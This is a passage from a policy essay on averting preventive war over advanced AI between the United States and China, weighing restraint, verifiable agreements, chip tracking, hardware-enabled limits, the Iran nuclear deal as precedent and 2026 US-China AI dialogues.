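The review objects that AGI Rideout needs equally good intelligence, because its proposed National Intelligence Center for AI would have to notice dangerous military uses early enough to counter them. This is a fair criticism, but a mistake would do less harm under AGI Rideout. A government that misread the evidence would waste money on an unnecessary countermeasure, while under MAIM it might bomb a harmless data centre.

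A more serious objection in the review is that self-improving AI could widen the leader's advantage faster than anyone could adapt. Mazarr's strategy has the same weakness because he expects progress to be gradual and uneven. If he is wrong, resilience might only delay defeat, and a government that expected defeat would still have a reason to attack.

### Whether restraint gives too much away

Patell and Guest argue that reassuring China is meant to benefit the United States, because a war between them would be extremely harmful to the United States even if it won. Some Americans would still see any reassurance as a concession to an adversary. But during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable instead of improving its chances of winning a nuclear war.

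This answers the objection in principle, but some measures require much larger sacrifices than others. The United States would give up almost nothing by publicly promising to respect sovereignty if it has no plans to dominate anyone. Storing chips abroad and using weapons that lock themselves could leave it weaker in an ordinary war, such as one over Taiwan. If Burdette and Demelash are right that preventive war is unlikely, only the measures that require little sacrifice are clearly worthwhile now.

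Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals wouldn't believe any promise from the leading state. They write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest answer that this ignores the possibility of building trust deliberately. In their model, a rival can also hold back from attacking without fully trusting the leader.

Trust between the United States and China has probably become harder to build since Patell and Guest argued, on 23 February 2026, that a record of restraint makes a country's promises more believable. Five days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran in the middle of negotiations. Chinese officials will know this when they decide whether to believe an American promise about AI. They will also know that Iran had no nuclear weapons, and may put more faith in their own arsenal than in American assurances.

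## Agreements and inspection between rivals

A promise of restraint reassures a rival only if the rival believes it. If an agreement includes inspections, each side can check what the other is doing and relies less on trust. In return, each gives up some of its secrets and some freedom to build what it likes.

### How inspection can remove the motive for attack

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state that can't see what its rival is building may attack on suspicion. In the earlier example, it attacks if it thinks the chance of a secret project is above 25%. Suppose it puts the chance at 30%, and inspectors then find nothing. If the inspectors would find a real project 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%, and the state no longer gains by attacking. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 25.5%, and an attack still looks worthwhile.

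An agreement also defines in advance what counts as a breach, so states don't have to guess what a foreign power will tolerate. Regular inspections should reveal a breach early, while the other side still has time to complain, cut off trade or restart its own project. A state caught cheating loses the agreement's benefits, such as access to chips, and its rival now knows what it is doing. None of this requires a threat of force, although some proposals for a ban add one.

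In the opening section's terms, such an agreement can lower both the chance that a state attacks (*a*) and the chance that tension alone leads to war (*n*). If it slows the project that the rival fears, it also lowers *b*.

### What else the inspectors see

Agreed limits on weapons would save both sides money, yet states rarely accept them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states refuse because inspections reveal too much, since someone who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. The paper finds the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because inspections could settle that fear.

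In their model, one state could arm in secret, and another could attack it, arm in response or offer it a deal. Let λ (lambda) be the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ (tau) the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. Let *G* be what the first state would gain from the new weapon, *k* the cost of trying, and *S* the savings from avoiding an arms race or war, which the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount for time, the first state keeps to the deal if

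[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*.

With invented values of 60 for *G*, 20 for *S* and 1 for *k*, inspectors need to catch cheating at least 17% of the time if the project has a 10% chance of success per period, and at least 79% of the time if it has a 30% chance. AI that speeds up its own development would raise λ, so an agreement about it would need closer inspection than one about a slower technology.

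The inspected state also has to feel safe from attack, and inspections can make an attack more valuable to its rival. Suppose the deal is worth 50 to the inspecting state, and an attack without inspections would be worth 35. If each ten percentage points of detection added 1 to the value of an attack, inspections that caught 79% of cheating would raise it only to about 43, and the deal would survive. If each ten points added 3 instead, an attack would be worth more than the deal once detection passed 50%. An agreement on the slow project, which needs only 17% detection, would still be possible, but one on the fast project, which needs 79%, would not.

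Coe and Vaynman show that rivals could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only what they were meant to check. Even the prospect of a decisive strategic advantage would then not rule out a deal. The practical task is to find inspections that check one fact about a rival's AI and reveal almost nothing else.

Inspections can fail when they reveal too much, as they did in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. He had some reason to believe this, since American officials told reporters in January 1999 that spies had worked under cover on the United Nations teams. Without full access, the inspectors could never reassure Washington. In 2002 American intelligence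 concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes continued, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers had more success limiting battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, than armies and air forces. Limits on those failed partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover its weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without the other's help. Similarly, the easiest AI agreement to verify would probably limit very large data centres or chip plants, which satellites can see. But such a limit would not constrain a country that found a better training method.

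### Why AI is harder to inspect than uranium

Inspections expose the most when the banned activity is small, quick, similar to civilian work or close to other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) extended this reasoning to technologies with both civilian and military uses in *Dual Use Deception*. In their chapter of the Perry World House collection, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian AI look almost identical, so an inspector would have to examine algorithms, training data and plans for using the system. AI is also used throughout the economy and much of the armed forces, so the same examination could reveal industrial secrets and military weaknesses.

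Both problems are smaller for nuclear technology. It has a narrow range of uses and its own buildings, and inspectors who visit a power station learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed when applied to general-purpose models. They also expect AI to make civilian and military versions of other technologies harder to tell apart. For example, a cargo ship that steers itself could become a warship without the crew quarters and other features that once distinguished warships.

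When technology makes weapons hard to tell apart from other equipment, governments can sometimes make the difference clear again. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles stood on similar launch sites. By the 1970s, both countries had moved their missiles into underground silos to protect them, while space rockets stayed above ground. This made missiles and space rockets easy to tell apart, although neither country had moved its missiles for that reason.

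Vaynman and Volpe want the leading AI states and companies to create such differences on purpose, through what they call an "AI cartel". Its members would put verifiable digital marks in military AI, run it on distinct chips or isolated networks, and require that it produce explanations of its decisions that people can check. Auditors would confirm that the marks were present and working. Countries that wanted military AI or security guarantees from a member would have to adopt the same standards. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports and denied sensitive technology to India until 2008.

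The cartel would need companies to join, and past agreements suggest they might if joining benefited their business. Timber firms accept certification because certified wood sells for more. American chemical companies supported the treaty against chemical weapons partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Diamond traders rely on customs officers in 86 countries to enforce the rules against conflict diamonds, which no company could do alone. AI companies have a similar incentive because governments are large customers and can set the terms of sale.

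Clear marks distinguishing military from civilian AI could protect civilian data centres in a crisis. Iran and Russia both justified their strikes by saying that commercial sites did military work, and that claim would be harder to make if military AI ran elsewhere. The marks would do much less to reduce the motive for preventive attack, because the system a rival fears most is a general one, which a civilian company would probably be training for ordinary customers. An auditor could confirm that the system carried no military mark without learning whether it was close to superintelligence.

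Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel works only if the first state to build AGI does not gain a massive advantage that would let it eliminate its rivals, and if compliance does not expose valuable corporate secrets. They also assume that the leading countries will reach each milestone at nearly the same time, which would leave little reason for a preventive attack. The cartel therefore suits the competition that Mazarr expects better than the sudden breakthrough that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

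### Tracking chips, inspecting data centres and locking hardware

Engineers have tried to make verification less intrusive by checking the computers instead of the algorithms.

A chip registry would record who owns each leading AI chip and where it is. This is practical because very few companies make the best chips. A chip can also give evidence of where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem more distant, but can't speed it up.

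Knowing where a chip is doesn't show what it is computing. Smugglers can also move chips before anyone registers them, and a country that makes its own can leave some off the registry. Researchers at CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand leading chips reached China illegally in 2024. The width of that range shows how poor the records were. Even so, tracking was the most developed of these methods by 2026. Nvidia built location software in late 2025, but customers could choose whether to use it, and there was no registry that both Washington and Beijing trusted.

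Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, measure the power they draw and examine the cables between them. Large training runs need very fast links among thousands of chips, so slower links would be evidence that a site was serving customers rather than training models. To check what the chips had done, inspectors could use a method that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the whole run. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training to confirm that the record matched the snapshots. They wouldn't need to examine every chip, because if 1% of the chips in a cluster were doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time.

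This method can't detect a run at an undeclared site. It also can't easily distinguish permitted use of a finished model from forbidden research with it. Governments could have started counting chips and measuring power in 2026, since neither requires new technology. Checking the computation itself was still a research problem, especially at sites holding customers' private data.

The most ambitious proposal would build verification into the AI chip itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small security processor sealed with the AI chip in a casing that detects tampering. The processor could certify that the chip had not been used in a training run above an agreed size, or prevent it from being used in one. The inspecting government would learn only whether the chip had complied with the limit, which is close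 to what Coe and Vaynman's result requires.

Both governments would have to trust the processor. Many cryptographers suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened at least one encryption standard, so China would be unlikely to accept an American design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries could design the processor together, or that each could install its own and have the device lock itself if the two processors gave different results. Each country could also make the casing for the other's chips, which would give each a reason to make the casing as hard to open as possible.

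Someone could cheat by doctoring chips at the factory, breaking the seals later or collecting chips that lack the processor. To catch factory tampering, Aarne and Petrie propose testing about one device in a thousand very thoroughly. Someone who slipped in 100 doctored chips would have about a 10% chance of being caught at this stage, rising to 63% for 1,000 chips and 99% for 5,000. This would be enough to enforce a limit on huge training runs, which need many thousands of chips, but it could easily miss a single compromised chip, which might be enough to copy a model out of the protected system.

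In 2025 these devices were still a proposal. The first versions would probably adapt commercial security features, which rarely have to withstand a hostile government. As far as is publicly known, no AI chip on sale in 2026 had such a processor. Chips already in use would need other monitoring until they wore out.

### The 2015 agreement with Iran

Iran's nuclear programme is the closest thing to a direct comparison between inspection and force, because governments tried both. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67%, far below weapons grade, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of that uranium. It shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and removed roughly two-thirds of its centrifuges. American officials estimated that Iran would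 then need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

IAEA inspectors watched the enrichment plants with cameras, electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment continuously. They also monitored uranium mines and the workshops that made centrifuge parts, so a secret plant would have needed its own secret supply chain. If Iran resisted a visit to a suspicious site, the agreement required it to admit inspectors within 24 days. The agency repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran slightly exceeded its heavy water limit twice in 2016 and corrected this both times.

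The agreement took effect in January 2016, and all its parties stayed in it until President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Inspectors had found no significant breach, but Trump objected that the limits would expire, that the agreement didn't cover missiles, and that Iran was using its new income to arm its allies in the region. Iran kept its stockpile within the limit until July 2019. It began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021 and removed many of the inspectors' cameras in 2022.

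During the 28 months the agreement was working, the world knew almost exactly how much enriched uranium Iran had. After the bombing of 2025 and the war that followed, inspectors couldn't say where much of it was. Inspection clearly did better than bombing at keeping the programme small and visible. No attack on Iran's nuclear sites is known to have happened while the agreement was working, but in July 2020 an explosion that many people blamed on Israel wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz. Other things had changed by then, but we would expect this order of events if inspection reduces the motive for attack.

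The agreement's critics could also point out that some limits would have started to loosen in 2026 and the main ones would have ended around 2031. Documents that Israel stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 showed that Iran had kept detailed records of its earlier weapons work. Iranian officials had also publicly refused visits to military sites, an example of the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. After the attacks of June 2025, Iran accused the IAEA of helping its enemies and suspended cooperation. A government that uses force may therefore find it harder to get inspectors back in.

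An AI agreement could also fail because of a change of government in one of the countries that signed it. Its inspectors would have nothing as easy to measure as uranium.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from hostile groups, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This is an easy place to start because neither government wants terrorists to have such models, but it does not address either government's fear of the other. An analysis from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credited the summit with making dialogue on AI more pragmatic.

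Xi visited Washington in September, and the two leaders agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents. The White House calls AI in general "super intelligence" and uses the same term for the dialogue. Both governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would require using the channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

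After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should take part in any decision to launch a major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Joe Biden and Xi made a similar statement in 2024, but only about nuclear weapons. The new understanding addresses the "flash war" that Brundage fears. It would not stop a preventive attack, which a human leader would order anyway, and Bessent mentioned no way to verify the understanding.

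Before the meeting, Bessent had also said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Shared tests could help governments judge how close a rival is to a dangerous ability. By early December the two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but they had announced no limits on AI development and no inspections.

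A warning can still affect how a rival responds. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, the players' response depended on whom they blamed, so a prompt message from Beijing could help a president decide whether to confront China or ask for its help. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and later agreed to notify each other of missile launches. Such links fail if one side doesn't answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

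Threats of preventive attack also give a government a reason not to use the channel. If China lost control of a powerful model and told Washington, it would confirm that it had built one. An American government that had promised to destroy such systems might use the warning to choose targets. For the channel to work, each government would probably have to promise not to attack in response to a report.

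American policy limits how much further the talks can go. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought these restrictions could test the improvement in relations. The restrictions also leave the United States with less to offer in a possible bargain, because access to chips is the most obvious reward for accepting inspections and Washington wants to withhold it whatever China does.

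Hatz reviews research on a similar problem in early nuclear diplomacy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed atomic energy under international control. On one account, Moscow rejected it because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and had a common interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries. If that is the right precedent, China won't sign an agreement that preserves an American lead, and the United States may not offer any other kind while it expects to win.

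The United Nations is unlikely to fill the gap soon. In 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientific experts on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, but confined both to non-military matters. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The UN panel could still give governments a common account of how fast AI is advancing, which might correct some exaggerated fears.

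### Cooperation among AI developers

Companies can lower some of the risk without waiting for a treaty. In Intelligence Rising, a careless race between two American companies made the players representing China more willing to use force. An agreement between those companies to slow down at a dangerous point would remove that reason for an attack.

Rival AI companies already cooperate in some ways. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they couldn't keep within limits they had set themselves. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and to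 help it, if that project comes close to building AGI first.

These promises are voluntary, and each company mostly judges its own compliance. Cooperation among American companies could also look threatening to China. If the companies pooled their chips and researchers to finish AGI more safely, Chinese officials might see a much faster national project. Joint testing and warnings about accidents are less likely to cause alarm, especially if Chinese companies take part.

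### The case against relying on agreements

Sceptics think arms control works worst when states need it most. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, cites Colin Gray's 1992 book *House of Cards* and argues that Washington becomes attached to the process of arms control, hesitates to call out violations and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP, 2026). The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty fits this criticism fairly well. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it didn't leave until 2019. A similar delay could be disastrous if the violation were a secret superintelligence project.

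States also abandon agreements openly. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists treaties on missiles, surveillance flights and conventional forces that had lapsed before Russia stopped sharing data under New START. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

Negotiation is also slow. Diplomats needed about 20 months to turn an interim deal with Iran into the 2015 agreement. If developers keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after talks of that length, a training limit that looked safe at the start would allow abilities that had originally required about six times as much computing. An agreement would need limits that officials could revise quickly, but each revision could reopen the dispute over them.

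The danger of complacency depends on what a government would do without an agreement. NIPP's criticism is strongest when a treaty replaces spying and defensive preparations. If both continue, inspectors provide extra information, and a government that ignores their warnings might have ignored its own spies too. A 2026 book by Vaynman finds that political uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can lead rivals to an agreement. Governments that previously relied on informal understandings tend to accept light monitoring, while those that expect deception take a calculated risk by agreeing to intensive inspection.

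A harder problem is how quickly a country could resume a banned project after leaving an agreement. When the agreement with Iran broke down, Iran had to rebuild its stockpile and reinstall centrifuges, which gave other governments time to respond. A country that left an AI agreement with its chips intact could begin a forbidden training run the same day. To get as much warning as the Iran agreement provided, the parties would have to disable the chips, move them abroad or install locks that took months to remove.
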